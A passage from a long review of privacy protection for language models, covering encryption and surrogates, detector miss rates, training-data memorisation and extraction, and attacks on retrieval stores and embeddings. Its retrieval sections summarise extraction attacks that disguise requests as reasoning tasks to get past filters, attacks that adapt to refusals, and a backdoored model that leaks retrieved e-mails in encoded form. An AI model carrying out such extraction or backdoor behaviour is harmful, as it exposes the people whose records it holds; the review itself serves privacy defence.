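| Medical abstracts, ClinicalBERT | 62.5 | 49.2 | 58.4 |
| Indian entrance exams, Med42 | 76.5 | 53.1 | 68.3 |
| US licensing exam, Aloe | 56.3 | 34.6 | 49.7 |

Selective encryption lowered exam scores by four to eight percentage points, and full encryption lowered them by 13 to 23. However, these results depend heavily on the answer options being readable. When HERALD encrypted the sensitive words in the options too, Med42's score fell from 68.3 to 57.7 per cent and Aloe's from 49.7 to 39.3, where guessing gives 25. Sheth and colleagues defend leaving the options readable because they contain only general medical knowledge. That is reasonable for an exam, but a doctor's letter doesn't come with a short list of diagnoses that includes the correct one.

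The results also come from models with at most eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), after training on thousands of encrypted examples. The researchers say that HERALD works with commercial models that a hospital can reach only over the internet, but these scores don't test that case, in which the model hasn't been trained on the ciphertexts. The longer text also slows training by about 30 per cent and a typical answer by about 15 per cent.

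Encrypting single words again raises the problem of minimum domain size. In an example from Sheth and colleagues, the number 5 becomes a full stop. If the alphabet is the letters, digits and punctuation on a standard keyboard, one character has 94 possible values, but the NIST draft requires a million. They also accept that context can reveal a word. If a note says that a patient's test for an encrypted disease "came back positive", a reader can guess at the disease without breaking the encryption.

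### Values the detector misses

HERALD also encrypts nouns and numbers that look important, in case its detector misses sensitive words. This reduces accuracy somewhat. Prϵϵmpt has no such fallback, so any value its detector misses goes to the provider in plain text.

In the translation test, the detector found 96 per cent of the distinct sensitive values. The sentences were short and contained about 1.3 such values each, so roughly one sentence in twenty exposed at least one. The summaries of books and films contained 8.04 different names on average, and the detector found 92 per cent of them.

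If each name has a 0.92 chance of detection and misses are independent, the chance that the detector finds every name in a summary with the average 8.04 names is 0.92^8.04 ≈ 0.51. About half of such summaries would therefore still expose at least one name. To reduce that to one summary in a hundred, the detector would have to find nearly 99.9 per cent of names.

Misses probably aren't independent. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report that the detector tended to miss unusual names such as "Co-tan", and the second of two names in a row, as when an actor's name follows the character's in brackets. If misses cluster in certain texts, fewer than half of the summaries expose a name, but those that do expose more names on average. Either way, about 64 names reach the provider for every hundred summaries. If the detector also tends to miss unusual names in customer letters, people with those names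 get less protection than people with common ones.

Marrick's ticket has three values on the firm's list. By the same arithmetic, if a detector finds 96 per cent of such values, about 1,150 of every 10,000 tickets like hers will go out with a name, birth date or card number in plain text.

In the 2026 version, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues respond that their guarantee is cryptographic and separate from the detector, so nobody should judge the replacement method by the detector's mistakes. They say that detectors will improve, and that Prϵϵmpt will improve with them without any change to its design. For values with a fixed pattern, simple matching rules already work well.

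This is right about the proof, and card numbers are much easier to find than names because they follow fixed patterns. But the chance of breaking a sound cipher on a large domain is close to zero, while the chance of missing a name in a long document may be about one in two. A firm that cites the theorem without giving its detector's miss rate leaves out by far the larger risk.

### Newer detectors and other languages

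Researchers usually score detectors by F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged values that are sensitive, with recall, the share of sensitive values that the detector flags. A score of 1 means no mistakes of either kind. In the first version of the paper, Prϵϵmpt's main detector, a model fine-tuned for the job, scored 0.99 on English names. The test samples were separate from the training samples but came from the same dataset. On the book and film summaries, the same detector missed 8 per cent of names.

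*REDACT* (2026), which introduces a new test set for detectors, gives a likely reason for the gap. The dataset, AI4Privacy, covers 23 languages, but its makers generated the text from templates, which limits its variety. Most of the other public test sets that *REDACT* reviews contain only English. None of them records whether a text discloses a value or only mentions a hypothetical, partial or already redacted one. A detector should treat "my card ends in 1111" differently from a full card number, and existing scores don't measure whether it does.

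General-purpose models have improved unevenly. In the two versions of Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' paper, the F1 score for French names rose from 0.643 with Gemini 1.5 to 0.840 with Gemini 2.5, but stayed at about 0.85 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. The two versions used different samples, so the comparison is rough. Scores fell short partly because models often mistook company names and e-mail addresses for personal names. Gemini 2.5 was better than the fine-tuned detector at finding sums of money in all three languages, but a firm that is hiding data from Google can't use it for that.

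Flagging too much text also does harm, because every needless replacement takes information away from the model. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (October 2026) therefore compares the recall of detectors when each is set to wrongly flag only 0.1 per cent of ordinary chatbot traffic. The paper's own detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons with recent detectors from NVIDIA, Fastino and OpenAI. That result uses the paper's own definitions of what is sensitive, and recall figures depend on such definitions. The paper warns that a detector can do well on standard tests and still flag a lot of harmless text.

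The evidence is weaker for languages with little training data. Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, tested detection in 13 such language settings. Their system uses fixed patterns for values like identity numbers and a language model for cases that depend on context. They report an F1 score, weighted towards common types of value, 82 per cent higher than that of detectors fine-tuned to recognise names and similar items, and 17 per cent higher than that of language models without special training.

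The gains are large partly because the other detectors did poorly. F1 can't exceed 1, so if one detector beats another by 82 per cent, the weaker one scored at most about 0.55. A firm that buys a detector based on its English results and then uses it on letters in one of these languages could miss a large share of the names. The firm would need to mark up a sample of its own letters by hand to see how many the detector misses.

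### Errors when the answer comes back

The software has to find the surrogates in the model's answer before it can decrypt them, and the detector can fail here too. Encrypted names are often odd combinations, such as "Paradise Arnoldo" or "Gheorghe Adamaène". Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that their detector missed both, which leaves the wrong name in the answer the user reads. Sometimes the detector caught only part of a value, such as 121.4 out of 121.445. Decrypting part of a number gives a wrong number, because FPE treats four digits and six digits as different domains. Detection was also worse in German and French than in English, so it was harder to find the surrogates in a translation than the sensitive values in the English original.

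The opposite mistake, decrypting something that Prϵϵmpt never encrypted, can happen to names as well as card numbers. If the model signs a reply to Marrick with an invented name, "Emma Clarke", decryption may change it to a different name before the letter goes out. The model can't detect this because decryption happens after it has answered. Checking against the original prompt prevents the mistake, but requires the user to keep the prompt until the answer arrives.

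Surrogates can also change the words around them in a model's output. When the researchers changed 150 million to 125 million in one sentence, the translation program OPUS-MT wrote the German abbreviation "Mio" where it had written "Millionen" before. This is harmless, but it is one reason a restored translation may differ from a translation of the original text.

Values that depend on one another are harder to replace. If the software replaces each name separately in "Paris is the capital of France", the model may read that Oslo is the capital of Brazil, and a question that relies on the link between the two no longer makes sense. "Rome is the capital of Italy" would keep the relationship, but Prϵϵmpt can't work this out for itself, so the user has to point out the relationship in a helper string. The researchers give a similar example with money, in which someone who earns $5,000 always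 saves $500. They say they don't know how to preserve such links in general, especially when the link isn't numerical.

Some questions can't be answered correctly once a value in them is replaced. If a customer asks about a product by its code and the software encrypts the code, the model will answer about a different product or none. The user can tell Prϵϵmpt to leave the code unencrypted, but the provider then sees it.

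## Experiments on fine-tuned models: memorisation and extraction

If a detector misses a name in training text, the model can memorise it, and anyone who uses the model then has some chance of extracting it. Researchers have measured this risk fairly well for models trained on unprotected text, but much less for models trained on text that contains surrogates.

### Memorisation and the attacks that reveal it

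Training adjusts a model's parameters to raise the probability it gives to each next word in the training text. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, point out that a model would do this best by storing every record word for word. Real models store only a fraction. Memorisation is this storing of specific passages, as distinct from learning general patterns, such as how a reply to a complaint usually begins.

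Lukas and colleagues classify attacks on personal data by what the attacker starts with. In extraction, the attacker can only query the model and collects any personal details it outputs. In reconstruction, the attacker also has a training text with the personal details blanked out, and tries to fill in one of them. In what they call inference, the attacker has the blanked text and a list of candidates that includes the right value.

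In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Finding out can do harm by itself if, say, every training record came from a cancer clinic. Researchers often score this attack by its AUC, the probability that the attacker rates a record from the training data above one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

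In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted passages of training data from GPT-2, a model OpenAI had trained on web pages. The passages included people's names and addresses, as Boutet and Magnana (2025) recount in *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs*.

In 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues reported recovering training text from commercial models too. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) conclude from such work that nobody can yet guarantee a model won't memorise a sensitive passage from its training text. Removing duplicates reduces memorisation, but models also memorise passages that recur in quite different wording.

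### Personal details in unprotected fine-tuning data

Many studies of fine-tuned models use public collections, such as the e-mails of the energy company Enron. A model may have been trained on these before fine-tuning, so a leaked address could come from either stage. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) avoids this problem by using data about invented people.

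Furukawa and Oprea took real medical and legal questions from Reddit and gave each asker a made-up name, birth date, e-mail address and home city. A language model extended each question into a longer conversation in which the assistant needed these details, for example to draft an e-mail to a doctor or find a nearby hospital. Each invented person appeared in two or three conversations on average. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on these conversations.

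Their attacker always knows the target's name, can query the model and can see the probabilities it gives to possible next words. The attacker then ranks guesses at the person's city, e-mail address or birth date. The researchers also ran the attack on the original model, before fine-tuning, to see how many values it would get right by luck. They left out New York and Los Angeles, which the original model suggested for nearly everyone.

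The table gives the percentage of medical targets whose true value was among the first 50 guesses.

| What the attacker knows besides the name | City, before fine-tuning | City, after | E-mail address, after | Birth date, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own record without the personal details | 8.0 | 22.6 | 20.8 | 2.6 |
| Only the subject and format of the dataset | 7.6 | 22.3 | 21.1 | 0.2 |
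| Background such as age and sex | 12.4 | 20.9 | 21.1 | 1.5 |
| A short summary of the symptoms | 12.1 | 20.0 | 20.7 | 0.4 |
| A few keywords about the symptoms | 12.2 | 19.8 | 21.0 | 0.4 |
| Nothing | 11.1 | 15.7 | 15.9 | 0.2 |

Allowing fifty guesses favours the attacker. With five guesses and only a name, the attack found 2.5 per cent of cities and 4.6 per cent of e-mail addresses. It rarely found birth dates. With fifty guesses and only a name, it found 0.2 per cent of them, close to the roughly 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing among 44,000 possible dates. An attacker with the target's own record found 2.6 per cent, which is well above chance.

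An attacker who knew only the dataset's format extracted cities and e-mail addresses about as well as one who held the target's record. A firm that trains on original tickets therefore can't rely on the tickets' secrecy for protection, because anyone who has received a few of its replies knows the format.

Leakage grew with model size. In tests that supplied a summary of the symptoms and allowed five guesses, fine-tuning raised the success rate for e-mail addresses by 4.8 percentage points in the seven-billion-parameter model and by 13.8 points in one twice as large. The rate fell slightly in a three-billion-parameter version. Llama-3.1-8B leaked about as many addresses as the Qwen model of similar size, and DeepSeek-LLM-7B leaked far fewer.

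Furukawa and Oprea found the same problem when they fine-tuned a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which outsiders can reach only through an interface that reveals less about the model's probabilities. When an attacker had only a name and 50 guesses, the success rate rose from 2.9 to 8.1 per cent for cities and from 5.5 to 13.2 per cent for e-mail addresses. These models are well behind the current ones, but the trend with size gives no reason to expect newer models to retain less.

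The researchers made sure the personal details appeared in the assistant's replies. This kind of fine-tuning trains a model to produce the replies, and the customer's messages affect it only as context. The boat-parts firm's riskiest text may therefore be its own answers, if they open with "Dear Helen Marrick" and repeat her address.

### What scrubbing removes

Lukas and colleagues tested scrubbing the text before training as a remedy. Their software replaced 21 kinds of value with the same marker, which also hides when a value is repeated. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, Enron e-mails and online reviews of healthcare providers, and compared scrubbing with differentially private (DP) training, which adds noise during training.

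The table shows the results for a model with 774 million parameters on the court judgments. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better.

| Measure | No protection | DP training | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Blanks filled correctly | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Right value picked from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
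| Membership inference (AUC) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

Scrubbing worked very well against attacks on the values themselves. The 1 per cent in the third row is what an attacker would get by picking at random. But Lukas and colleagues used the same detector to scrub the text and to look for leaks. If the detector missed a name in a judgment, it would probably miss the same name in the model's output, so the zeros mean only that the detector found no leaks. They accept that their figures are a lower bound.

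Furukawa and Oprea checked their scrubbing against the known details of their invented people. Microsoft's Presidio, a free detection tool, masked every e-mail address but left 38 per cent of locations readable. A firm that used it would train its model on many of the same cities that the attack recovered from unprotected text. But the researchers didn't attack the models they had trained on scrubbed text, so they don't report how many of those cities an attack would recover.

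### Surrogates in the model's answers

A model trained on surrogates learns to write them in its answers. Furukawa and Oprea gave their scrubbed models tasks that required personal details, such as editing a letter the user supplied. The scrubbed models avoided placeholders in 64.3 per cent of the medical answers and 84.8 per cent of the legal ones, while the unprotected models avoided them in every answer. A customer who asks a scrubbed model for a letter may therefore get one addressed to PERSON, even though the real name is in the prompt.

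Standard measures barely reflect this. Perplexity on the medical data rose only from 2.37 to 2.47 after scrubbing. Presidio also masked many things that weren't personal, including medication quantities that it mistook for dates, and a model can't learn sensible doses from notes that leave them out.

Replacing real names with made-up ones avoids awkward placeholders, but the model memorises the made-up names instead. Boutet and Magnana fine-tuned models on 928 hospital discharge summaries in which annotators had replaced the patients' details with realistic substitutes. The unprotected models produced more of these substitutes as training went on. An attacker who extracts "Joan Pellew" from such a model learns nothing about Marrick, but may mistake the name for a real customer's.

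Ciphertext gives stronger protection here. The models that Sheth and colleagues fine-tuned on encrypted clinical terms did not produce the original words, as one would expect of models that never saw them. Sheth and colleagues warn that such a model can still memorise. The memorised text would contain ciphertext, which is useless to an outsider without the key. They suggest combining their method with DP training.

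That protection could fail if the model reproduces a surrogate from someone else's record and software decrypts it for the user. Discarding the training key would prevent this, but Sheth and colleagues' system, HERALD, needs the same key in training and in use because the model has learned what each ciphertext tends to mean. It is safer to decrypt only surrogates that also appeared in the user's prompt.

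### The text around the surrogate

Boutet and Magnana also tested what happens when a hospital replaces only direct identifiers. They trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and the smallest version of GPT-2 for up to 64 passes through the summaries. One version of each was trained on the original summaries, and another on summaries with an "X" in place of every direct identifier. A further version was never trained to predict any identifier, direct or indirect.

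The privacy score ranged from 0, if a model produced every identifying term in the data, to 1, if it produced none. The score fell most for the model trained on the full summaries. It fell much less for the model trained on the "X" version, because that model still memorised indirect identifiers but had fewer of them to memorise. Only the training that skipped all identifiers kept the score roughly constant.

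This protection barely affected BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words, which rose from about 0.57 to 0.72 in all three versions. GPT-2 did less well, which Boutet and Magnana attribute to having blanked the identifiers in the text it was given.

They then tried to remove memorised terms from trained models, a process called unlearning. Their method, SANI, randomly resets half of the neurons in the last layer and then briefly retrains the model without using the unwanted terms as prediction targets. After one pass, the privacy score of the BERT model trained on full summaries rose by about 0.3. After 13 passes, about a fifth of the original training effort, the score was close to 1 and the model was as accurate as before. SANI also removed indirect identifiers from the model trained on the "X" version, with slightly lower accuracy.

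Two simpler methods did worse overall. Retraining without a reset kept accuracy highest but left more identifiers in the model. Resetting neurons in every layer removed about as many identifiers as SANI but slightly reduced accuracy.

SANI is useful to a hospital that has already trained a model and now wants to share it. It needs a list of the terms to remove, though, and a firm that could list "harbour master" could also have removed it from the tickets before training. In a test on terms from a collection of books, one pass of SANI cut the number of times BERT produced them from 470,000 to 60,000, but the rarest terms came out slightly more often than before. This is a concern for personal data, since a phrase that identifies one customer may occur only once.

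The privacy score is also rough, because it counts an identifying term wherever the model produces it, even in the wrong place. It may therefore include some common dates and place names that the model would have produced anyway. The direction of the result is still believable, because the membership test by Lukas and colleagues supports it. After scrubbing, their attacker could still separate training sentences from others with an AUC of 0.82, so the model had retained something of the sentences around the blanks.

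A model trained on Marrick's ticket with placeholders could therefore reproduce the sentence about the harbour master, which is enough to identify her.

### Gaps filled from elsewhere

A model can also supply a missing value that it learned before fine-tuning. Lukas and colleagues give the example of a scrubbed e-mail that reads "Hello [MASK], I like your homepage johndoe.com". A model can fill in the name even if it has never seen the original message. If the web pages used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, included the Port Carrow harbour office, a model could likewise replace NAME_1 in Marrick's ticket with her name.

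Neither group measured how often this happens to real people, because they designed their experiments to isolate leaks from fine-tuning. Lukas and colleagues excluded every value that the original model could already produce. Furukawa and Oprea used fictional people, so the web has no information about them. Even so, given only a name, their model included the right city in its first 50 guesses for 30 per cent of the legal targets before fine-tuning, mainly because many of the targets lived in the same few cities.

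Such guesses don't count as leaks in these studies, but a correct one still exposes the person, and a wrong one can link a medical history to a stranger. Replacing values in the fine-tuning text doesn't protect personal data that the original model already holds. Furukawa and Oprea cite 2024 work by Xiaoyi Chen and colleagues in which fine-tuning made such data easier to recover, and *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) studies the same danger using pairs of names and e-mail addresses from Enron.

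### Publishing a scrubbed copy of the training text

Some firms might train on the original text and release only a scrubbed copy. *R.R.* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests this case with four open models of up to eight billion parameters. The attacker has the scrubbed copy, can query the fine-tuned model and knows which public model the firm started from.

The attacker's first choice was correct for 11 to 26 per cent of the blanks in court judgments, 17 to 33 per cent in Enron e-mails and 22 to 29 per cent in a set of synthetic texts, depending on the model. Earlier methods recovered about half as many. Places were easier to recover than names, though some of the correct places were probably good guesses, since Meng and colleagues note that large cities such as New York come up often. Longer passages generally helped the attacker. With one model, success on the court judgments rose from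 23 per cent for passages of 50 to 100 words to 35 per cent for passages of 150 to 200 words.

Meng and colleagues conclude that "scrubbed training data is not safe", which is easy to misread. The models were trained on the original text, and only the attacker's copy was scrubbed. The experiment shows that scrubbing a published dataset gives limited protection if the firm also offers a model trained on the unscrubbed version. It doesn't show that a model trained on the scrubbed text would reveal the missing values.

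### Why the success rates differ

Success rates in these studies range from almost zero to 70 per cent, and most of the difference comes from what the attacker starts with. To reach 70 per cent, the attacker needs a list of 100 candidates that includes the answer. With 500 candidates the rate falls to 51 per cent, and with no list the attacker recovered 18 per cent of blanked names from the same model. The studies also count success differently. Meng and colleagues accept only the attacker's first guess, whereas Furukawa and Oprea allow up to 50 guesses.

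Larger models usually leak more. The largest GPT-2 leaked the most blanked-out names from the Enron e-mails and the reviews, but on the court judgments it leaked 13 per cent of them, less than the next size down.

Studies disagree on whether values repeated more often in the training text leak more often. Lukas and colleagues found that a value that appeared twice as often leaked about twice as often, and Boutet and Magnana also found that frequent terms leaked most. Furukawa and Oprea found no consistent link and suggest several reasons for the difference. The values in their study occurred fewer than ten times, whereas those in earlier studies occurred up to 100 times. Earlier work also mixed different kinds of value and counted any leaked value as a success, while their attacker had to link the right value to the right person.

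Meng and colleagues' results show that combining different kinds of value can be misleading. Their success rate was highest for values that occurred twice in a text and fell as values occurred more often. But names, which are hard to recover, made up 36 per cent of the values that occurred twice and 82 per cent of those that occurred six times.

This disagreement affects the choice of surrogate. If repetition does increase memorisation, deterministic replacement preserves the problem, because Marrick's surrogate appears in the training text as often as her name did. That surrogate may then be easier to extract than one that changes with each ticket. A fixed surrogate also keeps her tickets linked, which is partly why Lukas and colleagues chose a single marker for every value.

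### Differentially private training

DP training limits how much any one example can influence the finished model. At each step, the software caps each example's effect on the model's parameters, then adds random noise to the combined change. The guarantee applies to whatever unit the firm chooses, such as a sentence, a ticket or everything from one customer.

Lukas and colleagues protected single sentences with ε = 8, a value similar to those that Apple and Google have used in products. The formal limit at that setting is loose. An output may be almost 3,000 times (e^8) as likely with a given sentence in the training data as without it. By the formula given earlier for metric DP, with the distance set to 1, an attacker could have an advantage of 0.9993 in telling the two cases apart without violating the guarantee. The measured AUC of 0.5 indicates much better protection than the guarantee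 requires, but only against one particular attack, and a stronger attack might do better.

The guarantee also weakens when the same fact appears in several examples. If five sentences contain Marrick's name, the limit for all five together is ε = 40, which rules out almost nothing. Lukas and colleagues distinguish between the person who contributed a record and the person it is about. DP can hide that a particular employee's e-mail was in the training data, but if several employees wrote that Jane Doe has cancer, the model may still reveal it.

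DP training reduced extraction on all three datasets. The share of personal details that the attacker extracted fell from 23 to 3 per cent on the court judgments and from 7 to 2 per cent on the Enron e-mails, but only from 14 to 7 per cent on the healthcare reviews. The unprotected models sometimes leaked details that occurred only once in the training text, but the DP models never did.

DP training reduced quality substantially, raising perplexity on the court judgments from 9 to 14. Masking personal details in the unprotected model's output raised it just as much. DP training also needs plenty of data. With only 1,268 judgments, Lukas and colleagues couldn't produce a model that was both reasonably private and useful. Krčo and colleagues, citing work from 2025, still describe the loss of quality as often significant.

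Adding DP training to scrubbing lowered the AUC of membership inference from 0.82 to 0.5, while perplexity stayed at 16. A firm that already accepts the loss of model quality from heavy scrubbing may therefore be able to add DP training with little further loss, though this evidence comes only from GPT-2. Scrubbing also removed the repeated names that DP training protects poorly.

Lukas and colleagues suggest that firms that use DP could scrub only the details that recur and leave the rest for the model to learn from, since their DP models never leaked details that occurred once. They didn't test this. The detector would also have to recognise that "Helen Marrick", "Mrs Marrick" and "H. Marrick" are the same person, or it would treat a name that occurs three times as three names that each occur once.

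## Experiments on retrieval: document stores, embeddings and linked records

In a retrieval system the documents stay outside the model, so an attacker doesn't need the model to have memorised anything. For each question, the software copies relevant passages into the prompt, and the model can repeat them word for word. The system also stores an embedding of every passage, a list of numbers used for search, and researchers can often turn embeddings back into text.

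### From a document to an answer

Software cuts the documents into passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers (1,536 for one OpenAI model) that captures its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar embeddings, even if their wording differs. The software keeps the embeddings in an index and the text in a store beside it.

The same embedding model processes the question. The software compares the question's embedding with those in the index, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a standard method. The few highest-scoring passages go into the prompt. If an employee asks which customers the firm has billed twice, Marrick's ticket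 should score well, although it doesn't contain the word "billed".

The firm can replace sensitive values at three points along this route.

| When the firm replaces values | Text in the store | Embeddings in the index | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before indexing | Surrogates | Made from surrogates | Surrogates |
| After retrieval | Originals | Made from originals | Surrogates |
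| Only in the answer | Originals | Made from originals | Originals |

Replacing values only in the answer exposes the most data, because retrieved passages usually contain more than the question needs. *RAGLeak* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for the dates of a golf tournament and the retrieved e-mail also contains several e-mail addresses, a postal address and telephone numbers. The model in that experiment had a hidden backdoor, and when triggered, it wrote out the e-mail in a disguised form that the attacker could decode. A detector that checks answers for telephone numbers would probably miss the disguised ones.

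### Extracting stored documents through answers

An attacker who can only ask questions has to make the search bring up new passages and then make the model copy them out. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares six published attacks of this kind on 14 models and four collections of text, including the Enron e-mails. The researchers gave each attack 200 questions and scored it against the most it could have extracted. If a system retrieves five passages per question, that maximum is 1,000 passages, so a high score doesn't mean that the attacker extracted the whole store.

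The highest score was 88.3 per cent, with Gemini 3 Flash on the Enron e-mails. The same attack scored 83.2 per cent with GPT-5.1 but 6.8 per cent with DeepSeek-V3. Another attack scored 64.4 per cent with DeepSeek-V3, so a firm that tests its system against only one attack can't conclude much from a low score.

The scores were close to the product of how often the model copied passages out and how much of the possible maximum the search retrieved. For one of the simpler attacks on Gemini 3 Flash, these rates were 88.5 and 87.4 per cent. Their product is 77 per cent, and the measured score was 72.3 per cent. Models that were better at following instructions also tended to leak more (correlation 0.58). The correlation is moderate and the group of models is small, but the result gives no reason to expect newer models to leak less.

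Zhang and colleagues then added a filter that looked for suspicious questions. On a collection of financial texts, it cut one attack's score from 57.5 to 0.2 per cent. When they disguised the request as an ordinary reasoning task, the score rose to 59.6 per cent despite the filter. A further check that blocked answers too similar to the retrieved text lowered it to 26.5 per cent.

He and colleagues had earlier developed an attack that adapts to a model's refusals. It extracted 35 per cent of the data from a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from which previous attacks had extracted nothing. Withholding passages that weren't similar enough to the question helped somewhat, but made the system worse for ordinary users.

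Both teams stored the original text. Replacing sensitive values with surrogates would not stop a search from finding passages or a model from copying them, so an attacker could probably extract the stored text about as easily. The copied passages would contain surrogates, but the surrounding text would be unchanged. Extraction might even become easier, since models tend to refuse such requests when the content looks sensitive, as He and colleagues note, and text with surrogates looks less sensitive.

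### Recovering text from embeddings

Some firms store only embeddings, assuming that nobody can read them. In 2023 Morris and colleagues recovered 92 per cent of short passages exactly in their best setting. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the same method to newer commercial embedding models. They assume an attacker who has a stolen embedding and can use the public embedding model that produced it. One trained model guesses the text. Another compares the guess's embedding with the stolen one and corrects the guess, up to five times.

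The texts were 60 to 80 characters long, about one short sentence. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related requests and 24.5 per cent of general ones, ignoring differences in capitalisation and some differences in spacing. With Mistral's model, it recovered 31.6 and 18.5 per cent respectively. Many of the other reconstructions were close in meaning to the original.

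These rates may not carry over to a real store, where passages are often much longer. The health texts were also chatbot requests, many in stock phrases, rather than medical records. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers, so an attacker might recover the gist of a ticket but get the customer's name wrong.

Adding random noise to embeddings doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack designed for embeddings protected in this way.

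*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) is a rare test on cleaned text, using hospital notes with the patients' identities already removed. In the examples shown, the attack recovered the first sentences of the notes almost completely, but not the identities, which had never reached the embedding model. If Marrick's ticket were embedded with surrogates, a successful attack would return the surrogates and the harbour master.

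A firm has to replace sensitive values before it computes the embeddings. If it replaces them only in the stored text and keeps an index built from the originals, searches still match real names, and a thief may recover some of those names from the index. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends protecting the index like any other store of sensitive data, since "whoever reads it reads the corpus".

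### Experiments with replaced text

Few experiments have put cleaned text into a retrieval system, and those mostly replaced the sensitive data with labels, general descriptions or made-up values. None tested format-preserving ciphertext or vault surrogates. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' system answered every question correctly with encrypted values, but they put the document straight into the prompt instead of retrieving it.

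In *Not All Entities are Created Equal*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2026) replaced details with general descriptions before indexing, so that "32 year old male" became "a certain age a gender". They ran the original questions against the altered store. With one embedding model, replacing every detected detail left the top result unchanged for only 41.5 per cent of questions about medical conversations and 74.3 per cent of questions about Enron e-mails. Replacing only selected details, which their system chose by weighing privacy risk against usefulness, raised these figures to 67.2 and 92.3 per cent.

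Much of the damage came from replacing drug names as well as personal details. A firm that removes only names and card numbers would avoid that part of it. The questions also kept their original wording, and a search that put the same surrogates into them might have found more.

Zhu and colleagues did attack the altered store. With selective replacement, the rate at which private details leaked into answers fell from 0.23 to 0.17 for the medical conversations and from 0.63 to 0.33 for the e-mails. They describe the protection as comparable to that of full replacement but report no leakage rate for full replacement. They counted only details that their detector had found, and they accept that it missed some.

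*A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2026) compared replacing private information in the document store with replacing it in the answer, using 800 news articles, e-mails and court cases. GPT-4o mini was asked to summarise each text and to list its private details. The same model then scored how much of the original private information each answer contained, from 0 (none) to 100.

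| Replacement | E-mails, in the store | E-mails, in the answer | Court cases, in the store | Court cases, in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 31 | 38 | 40 | 57 |
| Typed label | 48 | 43 | 59 | 67 |
| Made-up value | 30 | 18 | 34 | 26 |

Deletion and labelling used the same detector and removed the same values, so the gap between them must come from the labels or the scoring. The scoring instructions included placeholders among the private details the model was to list, which probably inflated the scores for labels. The scores also cover only what the reader of the answer sees. When Bodea and colleagues replaced values in the answer, the company running the model had already received the originals.

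Replacing sensitive data in the answer seemed to preserve summaries much better than replacing it in the store. On the e-mails, summaries shared 95 per cent of their wording with the original summary, by one measure, when the deletions were made in the answer, against 33 per cent when they were made in the store. But this comparison favours editing a finished summary over writing a new one. By a measure of meaning, the scores were much closer, at 0.84 and 0.79.

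*Privacy-Preserving RAG by Concealing Sensitive Information from External LLMs* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that replaces sensitive values after retrieval. A small model on the firm's own computers makes one table of aliases for the question and all the retrieved passages, and software uses the table to restore the original values in the answer. With Claude Sonnet 4 writing the answers, the best version hid the value the question asked about in 89.7 per cent of cases, and in 83.7 per cent it both hid the value and returned the correct one to the user.

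The best small model replaced 77.8 per cent of sensitive values across whole documents. Each document had about 15 sensitive values, so about three per document went to the provider unchanged. The store and the index also kept the originals.

Experience with one working system suggests that replacing sensitive data before indexing needs repeated checking. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes an assistant that helps support staff at Romania's agency for rural investment find past solutions. The software made 64,701 replacements in 15,073 support tickets before indexing them, and a check found none of the targeted patterns left. The assistant then reproduced a technician's full name in response to a test question. The software had a list of usernames but didn't detect full names in signatures and other free text.

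The agency added 523 full names to the list. It also found that the list included two ordinary Romanian words by mistake, and the software had masked them everywhere for eleven days, damaging about 3,000 passages. Even so, masking improved the assistant's answers on a small test. When the retrieved tickets contained placeholders, the model wrote templates for staff to fill in and stopped copying a previous applicant's details.

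### One customer in three documents

Mușetoiu's assistant doesn't need to know which tickets belong to the same person, and it refuses to look up an applicant's details. The boat-parts firm does need this. Suppose Marrick's ticket has led to two more documents in its store:

- **Ticket:** the harbour master in Port Carrow apologises for writing late because of her husband's heart operation.
- **Refund record:** accounts staff have noted that she can't pay her other invoice until he is back at work.
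- **Delivery note:** the driver should leave her parcels in the boat shed, because the house is empty on weekdays.

If the firm replaces "Helen Marrick" with "Joan Pellew" in all three documents, an employee can still search for the real name, because the software converts it to "Joan Pellew" and finds every document. But a thief who copies the store can work back from the surrogate to the real name. The ticket leads to the harbour office's website and to Marrick, and the shared surrogate then connects her to the unpaid invoice and the empty house in the other two documents, neither of which would have identified her on its own.

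If three documents each use a different made-up name for the same person, a thief can't use the name in one to find the other two, but neither can an employee. Someone could still link the documents if all three quote the same order number or the date of the operation.

The risk grows with the number of linked documents. Suppose each document has an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a phrase that identifies its subject. With separate surrogates, the risk for each document stays at 5 per cent. If n documents share one surrogate, a single identifying phrase exposes them all, and the chance that at least one document contains such a phrase is 1 − 0.95^n, or 14 per cent for three documents and 64 per cent for twenty.

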